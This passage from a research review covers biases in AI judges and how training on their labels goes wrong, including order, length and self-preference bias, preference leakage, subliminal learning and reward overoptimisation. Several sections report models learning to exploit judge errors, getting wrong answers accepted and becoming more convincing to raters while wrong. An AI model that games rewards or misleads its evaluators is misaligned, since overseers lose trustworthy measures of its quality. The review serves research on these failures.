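Researchers measure order bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, by showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders. If position has no effect, each position wins half the verdicts. The table gives results for six of the 21 judges. MT-Bench compares verdicts with experts' preferences, and JudgeBench compares them with objectively correct answers.

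| Judge | Verdicts for the favoured position, MT-Bench | Agreement with experts, MT-Bench | Correct verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 82.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% | 81.0% | 64.5% |

These judges agree with experts to a similar degree, but their order bias differs by a factor of almost 100, and one of them is wrong on more than a third of JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on MT-Bench could easily pick a poor one. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by κ on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

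Norman and colleagues emphasise that κ, which corrects agreement for chance, is only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, 34 to 41 points below the raw agreement. Chance cannot explain the whole gap. To explain it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance agreement would have to be 69%, which is too high for a benchmark whose labels are fairly evenly split. The raw agreement rate excludes pairs that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them, so some of the gap probably reflects how badly AI judges predict ties.

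Position can also decide every verdict even when each position wins half the time. This happens if a judge picks whichever answer is shown first for half of the pairs, and whichever is shown second for the rest. Researchers therefore also report how often the judge's preferred answer changes when the order is swapped.

By that measure, order bias is common. All eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertisements, failed the swap test on at least 24% of verdicts, and the average was 31%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Long answers can make the bias worse. In one dataset from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs.

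A judge's order bias can differ greatly between tasks. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its favoured position in only 54% of verdicts. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when the same model compared pairs of summaries in both orders, it chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first position both times in only one. Developers therefore have to measure order bias on their own tasks, which they can do without human labels.

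Order bias mostly affects close calls. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are for students to understand, and found that position mattered mainly when the texts were close in the ranking. A developer can run each pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie, or average the two verdicts as Lee and colleagues did. This doubles the number of AI labels but still costs far less than asking a person. Random ordering is a cheaper precaution for training data. The reward model isn't told which answer the judge read first, so randomizing the order turns the bias into noise.

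### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Unlike position, length is a property of the answer, so a reward model can learn to reward it.

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length between answers and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which would make length irrelevant in practice. They cite work from 2023 that reported large effects. A result this close to zero is surprising because longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should favour them slightly. The test also used only one set of instructions, and others might give a different result.

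A correlation between length and score cannot show whether judges favour length itself or the extra content. Researchers can separate the two by changing the content while keeping the length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long clinical answers with unrelated questions, and some AI judges still scored the answers highly. Length bias therefore persists, though newer judges may have less of it on ordinary comparisons.

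Neither kind of test can show how much length bias would matter in training. The judges in these studies scored existing answers, but a model in training can produce lengths and styles that no test included. A bias that affects one verdict in a hundred in these tests could become important if the model learns to trigger it every time, or could stay harmless if the reward model never learns it.

### Self-preference

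Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may be better, in which case preferring them is correct.

Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The measure is:

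self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the model ranks it third and the others rank it fifth, the self-preference is 2. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Giving the judges a rubric made little difference. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 0.09 places, so a wish to promote a named model cannot be the cause. In simulated conversations with patients, the effect was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 places).

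The comparison is with other AI judges rather than doctors, so it does not show which ranking was right. A model that ranks a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it when answering and mark that recommendation as correct when judging. This would produce self-preference even if the model had no bias towards its own style. It would still harm a developer who uses a model to label its own answers, because the judge would miss the same mistakes the model makes when answering.

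Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies confused self-preference with uncertainty. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will often pick its own wrong answer by guessing. To correct for this, they took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and recorded how strongly the judge favoured its own. They then repeated the measurement with the judge's answer replaced by an equally bad one from another model, and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

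On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average of 39.1% of its vote and other models' inferior answers 32.3%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a self-preference of only 6.8 points. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and found that about half of the results stopped being statistically significant after this correction.

The effect remained after the correction, and it may grow with model size. For Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the corrected figure on AlpacaEval was zero or slightly negative. It rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The uncorrected measure had suggested the opposite trend, because larger models voted for their own inferior answers less often. But these results depend on three other AI models' judgments of which answers were inferior, and most of the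 models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

Uncertainty poorly explains what Ansari and colleagues found in newer models. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle on average, so a model whose answers other judges rank near the top would get a negative score. All eight scores were positive, including those of the models that wrote the best answers.

Using another model from the same company may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, and one in which they favoured models that behave similarly to themselves, regardless of who made those models.

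### Examples that make a judge lenient

Developers often put a few worked examples in an AI judge's instructions, and these can introduce bias. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which had to accept or reject another model's answers to questions about videos. They changed only the four examples in its instructions. Human annotators judged the same 200 answers in each dataset, and an AI model settled their disagreements.

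| Accepted examples out of four | Acceptance rate, NExT-QA | Acceptance rate, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples skewed towards acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but the opposite skew did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so an accepted example adds to the bias, while a rejected one only cancels it. Measuring the judge's internal scores would test this explanation, but they did not do so.

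The result comes from one small judge and one skewed set in each direction. The set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, but the jump was probably too large for that to be the cause. The experiment did not test four rejected examples, which might have lowered the rate. The finding still matters in practice because developers tend to choose good answers as examples, which inflates scores.

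With one balanced set of examples, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA was within a point of the human rate, but it was wrong on 41% of the answers. It wrongly accepted 40 and wrongly rejected 42, so the errors almost cancelled out in the average. This judge had little bias and many errors, the reverse of what Lambert's rule predicts. Asking it again would not help, because with random variation switched off it would make the same mistakes.

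### Why adding judges helps little

Using a panel of different models does little to correct one judge's errors if the judges tend to be wrong about the same items.

A formula from survey statistics expresses this as a number of effective votes. Suppose k judges have equally variable errors and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing k by this factor gives the number of independent judges with the same variance:

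effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

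| Number of judges | Effective votes, φ = 0.391 | Effective votes, φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 10.0 |

The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/φ. At Kohli's correlation, a hundred judges provide only a third of an effective vote more than nine judges do.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for its best member. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Developers need human labels to find out which member is best, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for those who have none.

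When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about one such item in 5,000. If developers send people only the items on which AI judges disagree, nobody will review the mistakes that all the judges share.

Choosing models from different companies made the judges' errors only slightly less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The pair with the highest correlation, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly changed the result.

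#### The comparison with people

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three datasets, roughly twice as many as the nine AI judges. The formula gives an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 for the human panels.

Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the distribution of the 100 human ones, so the simulated people's errors are related only because some items are harder than others. Real annotators who trained together and read the same instructions could share more errors. The same 100 people also supplied the correct answers, so the calculation cannot detect an error that most of them made. It still supports Lambert's rule in one respect, because adding people corrected individual slips and adding AI judges mostly did not.

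#### Thirty-two judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, show that the answer depends on what the judges are supposed to match. They gave 32 models the same three kinds of task and asked a different panel of 32 models to judge whether online comments are toxic.

| What the panel has to match | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer (effective votes) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
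| The spread of human opinion (people) | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| The variety of people's departures from the average (people) | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The middle row compares the panel with a small random sample of people. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, while the AI judges split 90%, 10% and 0%. The squared differences add up to 0.14. A random sample of m people would have an expected squared error of 0.54/m, so the panel is as accurate as a sample of 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9, people.

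The last row measures whether the judges differ from the human average in different ways. A panel can score well on this and still be far from human opinion, because each member may be wrong in a different way. The first two rows are more useful to someone who wants labels.

A panel can still be good value. At one cent a label, 32 AI labels cost 32 cents, while the two to four people they replace would cost $2 to $4 at $1 a label. But Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never raise the middle row above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 for the three language tasks, so a developer who needs the accuracy of ten people still needs human labels.

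Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges in small panels with weaker but less similar ones, which raised the panels' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, which favours the chosen panels.

Judges can share habits unrelated to whether an answer is correct. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of how wordy various answers were. The AI ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, and the human ratings 0.44. People were evidently judging something besides length, perhaps whether the words were needed. Adding more AI judges would make the ratings a more precise measure of word count without bringing them closer to what people meant by wordiness.

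### Whose values AI judges reflect

Contested questions may have no correct label, in which case an AI judge that consistently leans one way favours some people's views over others'. In the toxicity result, for example, 32 AI judges captured the variation in what people consider toxic about as well as one or two randomly chosen people would. In the study of TikTok comments, both AI judges labelled comments about border control hostile far more often than people did. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to treat one side of a political argument as abusive.

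Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models questions from American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Durmus and colleagues used international surveys in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), and found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

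Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and they asked those models for their opinions instead of having them judge other models' answers. A judge with a political lean might still apply a clear rubric fairly. The lean is more likely to affect labels when the instructions use broad words, such as "harmful" or "appropriate", that the judge must interpret.

Human labels also come from particular people, such as InstructGPT's contractors. If a group is missing, a developer can recruit annotators from it. The nearest equivalent with an AI judge is to tell the model to answer as someone from that group would. When Durmus and colleagues told a model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved towards those of the country's people, but some relied on stereotypes.

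## Training experiments: what happens to errors in substitute feedback

A bias in an AI judge that is too slight to matter in an evaluation can still do serious damage in training. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a language model's style more conversational using an AI judge's labels. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of pairs. After DPO on 240 pairs, the model's answers were about two-thirds shorter. Nothing in the labels required answers that short, but training kept moving the model towards shorter answers because the judge had usually chosen them.

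### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can push training before it makes answers worse. Tracking true quality throughout would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of answers.

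The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models (proxies) on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

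The labels contained no errors, because the gold model defined what was correct. The proxies gave inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in their training data. A developer with perfect human labels would therefore still face overoptimisation.

#### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised assistant had moved from the original one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the optimised assistant gives, this takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, then averages over answers. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is:

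KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL of 1.8, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. The distance d is the square root of KL, so these are distances of about 1.4 and 2.4. The following curves fitted the gold score, with the original assistant's score set to zero:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gain rises faster at the start when α is higher and disappears sooner when β is higher. The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at a distance of 2.5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

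The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL distances can be compared only within one method.

#### Why true quality falls

Random error alone would not produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Picking answers with high proxy scores then means picking some that are good and some that were lucky. Gao and colleagues show that the share of the proxy's gain that is real is:

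real share = Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true score, 80% of the gain is real and the rest is noise, however hard the developer optimises, so the answers still improve.

The fall probably comes from extrapolation. If longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The assistant then writes answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more does harm or has no benefit. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up. Such an error can dominate the result of training even if it appears in none of the answers that people judged.

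### How many labels it takes to raise the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons brought none, so the developer has to buy new labels. Weak evidence suggested that equally accurate proxies are equally robust, whether the accuracy comes from more labels or a larger model. If so, a developer can replace some human labour with computing power.

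Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which answers have normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The developer can gain by optimising harder if K is the smaller of the two terms, but only more labels will help if the logarithm is smaller. Collecting ten times as many labels raises the logarithm by about 2.3, so it justifies only 2.3 more units of KL.

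To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted.

By this fit, the first 10,000 or so comparisons bring half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. Improving by the same full amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A curve that rises with log M itself fitted almost as well, and it gives 150 million. At $1 a label, the second improvement would cost between $150 million and $1.2 billion, compared with $300,000 for the first. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that buying more labels of the same kind soon becomes a poor way to prevent overoptimisation.

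The pattern persisted when the researchers used noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. But the experiment added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement may have come from greater variety, which a developer could get without collecting more labels by spreading 600 labels over 600 prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they reweighted existing answers instead of training an assistant. Their theory covers noisy labels but not labels from a consistently biased judge.

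### Optimisation finds the judge's mistakes

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overoptimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers.

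Length bias also shows why tests on existing answers can be misleading. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research on the reward that a model implicitly learns through DPO. This reward correlated only weakly with length on pairs from the training data, but substantially on answers from the trained model.

Removing a known bias from the data may not be enough either. In the experiment on conversational style, the trained model's answers still became shorter when chosen and rejected answers had balanced lengths across the dataset. This happened even when the two answers in each pair differed by at most 30 characters, because a conversational style tends to be brief. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues more generally that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards others.

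Selecting from many answers can turn a rare mistake by a checker into a common one in the training data. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. About two-thirds of the solutions it accepts will be wrong. With four attempts, the checker has an 11% chance of accepting at least one, so the problem will usually stay out of the training data. With 64 attempts, the chance rises to 86%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns of this effect in repeated rounds of DPO, where more attempts bring in more of the problems on which the checker is least reliable.

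*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an AI judge that rated computer code from 1 to 5. The system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric, so the judge stopped giving ratings and the software filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's 4s and 5s had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric. In another case, a single corrupted label led the system to delete correct rules for checking legal compliance. Wahi's system changed instructions and did not train a model, but any process that searches for a higher score can exploit mistakes like these.

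### Models that judge their own answers

Human labels stay fixed while a model improves, and so do most AI judges. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this limit by having a model judge its own responses, so that its judging could improve along with its responses.

The researchers trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model assess existing answers and kept the assessments that ranked the answers as people had. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The model trained in each round wrote and judged the answers for the next.

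| Model | Added training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First | Human-written examples and judging examples | 9.94% |
| Second | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 15.38% |
| Third | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 20.44% |

The win rate doubled without any new human labels, although GPT-4 did the grading and may share some of the model's preferences. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became better at judging, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. They expect the gains to level off in practice, but three rounds are too few to show where.

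*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the method, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 55% of the time and correctly 45% of the time. If each round of training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, the share of wrong answers rises to 60%, then 69%, then 83%. If the correct answer had started at 55%, its share would have risen just as fast. This training makes the model more consistent, which helps only on questions it already tends to get right.

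Yuan's model judged answers by written criteria instead of its own probabilities, so it could reward a good answer that it rarely gave. But some of those criteria concern style. One of the five points went to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" that were also direct, well organised and helpful. If the model misapplies such a criterion, each new round can reinforce the mistake, and no outside label corrects it.

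### Judges that favour their students

Developers often use one AI model to write training answers and another to grade the trained model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges tend to favour models trained on answers from the judge itself or from a related model. This differs from self-preference, because the judge did not write the answers it is grading.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model (the student) on each set of answers, then had all three large models compare the students' answers on two benchmarks. For each student in a pair, they calculated:

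excess = (win rate when its own teacher judges − average win rate from both teachers) / (average win rate from both teachers)

The preference leakage score is the average excess of the two students. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B as the student. At that score, two equally good students would each win about 62% of comparisons judged by their own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher.

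The effect became weaker as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the writer of the answers and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

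The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whichever small model the researchers used as the student. The score measures only how far two judges differ, so it would be close to zero whether both were fair or both had the same bias.

Leakage also depends on how the developer uses the AI model. The score of 23.6% is for students that imitated AI-written answers. The score was 5.2% when students first learned from human-written examples and the AI models supplied only preference labels for DPO. A developer who replaces only the preference labels therefore risks less leakage than one who also replaces the answers. Mixing in human-written answers lowered the score roughly in proportion, but Li and colleagues did not find an amount of AI-written data small enough to be clearly safe.

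The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever its style.

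### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Style is visible in the text, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, provided that teacher and student share a base model. They called this subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. After removing everything except numbers and separators, they trained a student model on 10,000 of these lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

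Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The researchers trained the student with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The result depended on the rank, which sets the size of the addition. The student named the wolf in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

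The rate also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% figure is for students that had the same system prompt in training and testing. The rate was 12.9% when the test had no system prompt, and it reached 97.9% at rank 8 when the prompt in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the training method. That is only partly reassuring, because LoRA is popular and a developer may well use the same system prompt in training and in the finished product. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Neither result shows that an undesirable trait can pass through preference labels, which carry much less information than text. But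 a person who reads every example of AI-written training data may still miss something that changes the student.

### Models that learn to convince people

Human judges also have weaknesses that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out overoptimisation caused by the gap between the labels people give and what they want, because the gold model stands in only for the labels. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, because people judged it by what they could see.

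Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made a language model's wrong answers more convincing to raters working under time limits. If a developer measures progress by such raters' approval, some of the apparent improvement will be the model getting better at misleading them. This error is a bias, so collecting more labels from such raters would not remove it.

Similarly, in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a model trained against an AI judge became less accurate late in training as it learned to get wrong solutions accepted. In both cases the reward depended on the judge's approval, so a convincing wrong answer received as much reward as a correct one.

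The differences between human and AI judges are mainly practical. A developer can pay for experts or give people more time, while an AI judge with a blind spot will probably keep it however often it rereads an answer. An AI judge that scores every new answer during training also gives the model many more chances to find the judge's weaknesses. When a reward model is trained on human labels, its errors add to the raters' own. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so comparing them cannot show whether people or AI judges are easier to mislead.

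### What the remedies cost in human labour

Developers can collect fresh human labels as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by:

extra gain = β × d × log k

The table assumes 20,000 labels per round at $1 each.

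| Rounds | Extra gain, as a multiple of β × d | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 40,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 80,000 | $80,000 |
| 14 (as for Llama 2) | 2.64 | 280,000 | $280,000 |

Four rounds bring just over half the benefit of 14 for less than a third of the price. This is a prediction, not a test result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also does not show whether four rounds of 20,000 labels are better than one round of 80,000. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, which repeated the same volley, is direct evidence that collecting labels only at the start can fail.

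One remedy that needs no new labels is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same labels and use the lowest of their scores. An answer that exploits a weakness in only one model then gets a low score. In simulations, conservative ensembles such as this reduced overoptimisation, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. But ensembles do not help when all the models make the same mistake. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

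The penalty for moving away from the original assistant also needs no labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, it had only the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the experiment on conversational style, the researchers restored most of the lost length by also training the model to imitate the chosen answers. They had to find the right amount of imitation by trial and error, since too much removed the new style. They used a length limit set in advance to reject the versions with very short answers before anyone had to read them.

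An unrelated judge is useful for checking the result. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a judge that plays no part in training, because a fall in its score can reveal a problem while the reward is still rising. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using a judge from a different series of the same model family removed most of the leakage. But in Kohli's study, even judges from different families shared many errors, so a second AI judge may miss the same problems as the first.

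Li and colleagues also tried to correct a biased judge, GPT-4. They used human-labelled pairs of answers in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. Before any correction, GPT-4 wrongly preferred that answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other one. Telling the judge about the problem or rewriting the answers did not reduce this gap, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

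People still have to check that a remedy has worked, but this takes far fewer labels than training does. A sample of 400 human verdicts measures the share of acceptable answers with a typical error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Ten such checks during training need 4,000 verdicts, which cost $4,000 at $1 each. If the model has learned to convince ordinary raters, the developer needs experts with enough time to find the mistakes. If each verdict takes half an hour of an attorney's time, at $308, the same ten checks cost about $1.2 million.

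## Developers' reports: what has replaced human labels in released models

In 2023 Meta reported that contractors had made 1,418,091 comparisons and written 27,540 example prompts and answers for Llama 2. For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one and marked how much better it was. At $1 to $10 each, the comparisons alone would have cost $1.4–14 million. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gave the percentage of human comparisons in each subject, but not the total number.

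Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published unusually detailed reports in 2025. In both, programs and AI judges score most of the answers, and people work mainly on the steps before scoring.

### Verifiable rewards in DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each round of training had four steps:

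1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning followed by a final result.
2. A program checked the result. For mathematics it compared the result with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming it ran the code against tests.
3. A second rule checked the format, such as whether the reasoning stood between the required markers. Accuracy and format had equal weight.
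4. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the other 15, and made the better answers more likely.

The last step uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all follow the format, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that the model sometimes, but not always, answers correctly.

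Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers without human judgement. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors. Guo and colleagues avoided using a reward model for these questions because they had seen models exploit reward models' errors in long training runs.

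#### The human work behind the checks

The table shows the questions that DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning.

| Subject | Questions | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Match with the correct option or number |
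| General requests | 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Reward models |

Nobody labelled the model's answers to the first four kinds of question, but people had already done much of the work for other reasons. Teachers and competition organisers had written mathematics problems with answers, and programmers had reported bugs on GitHub and written tests for the fixes.

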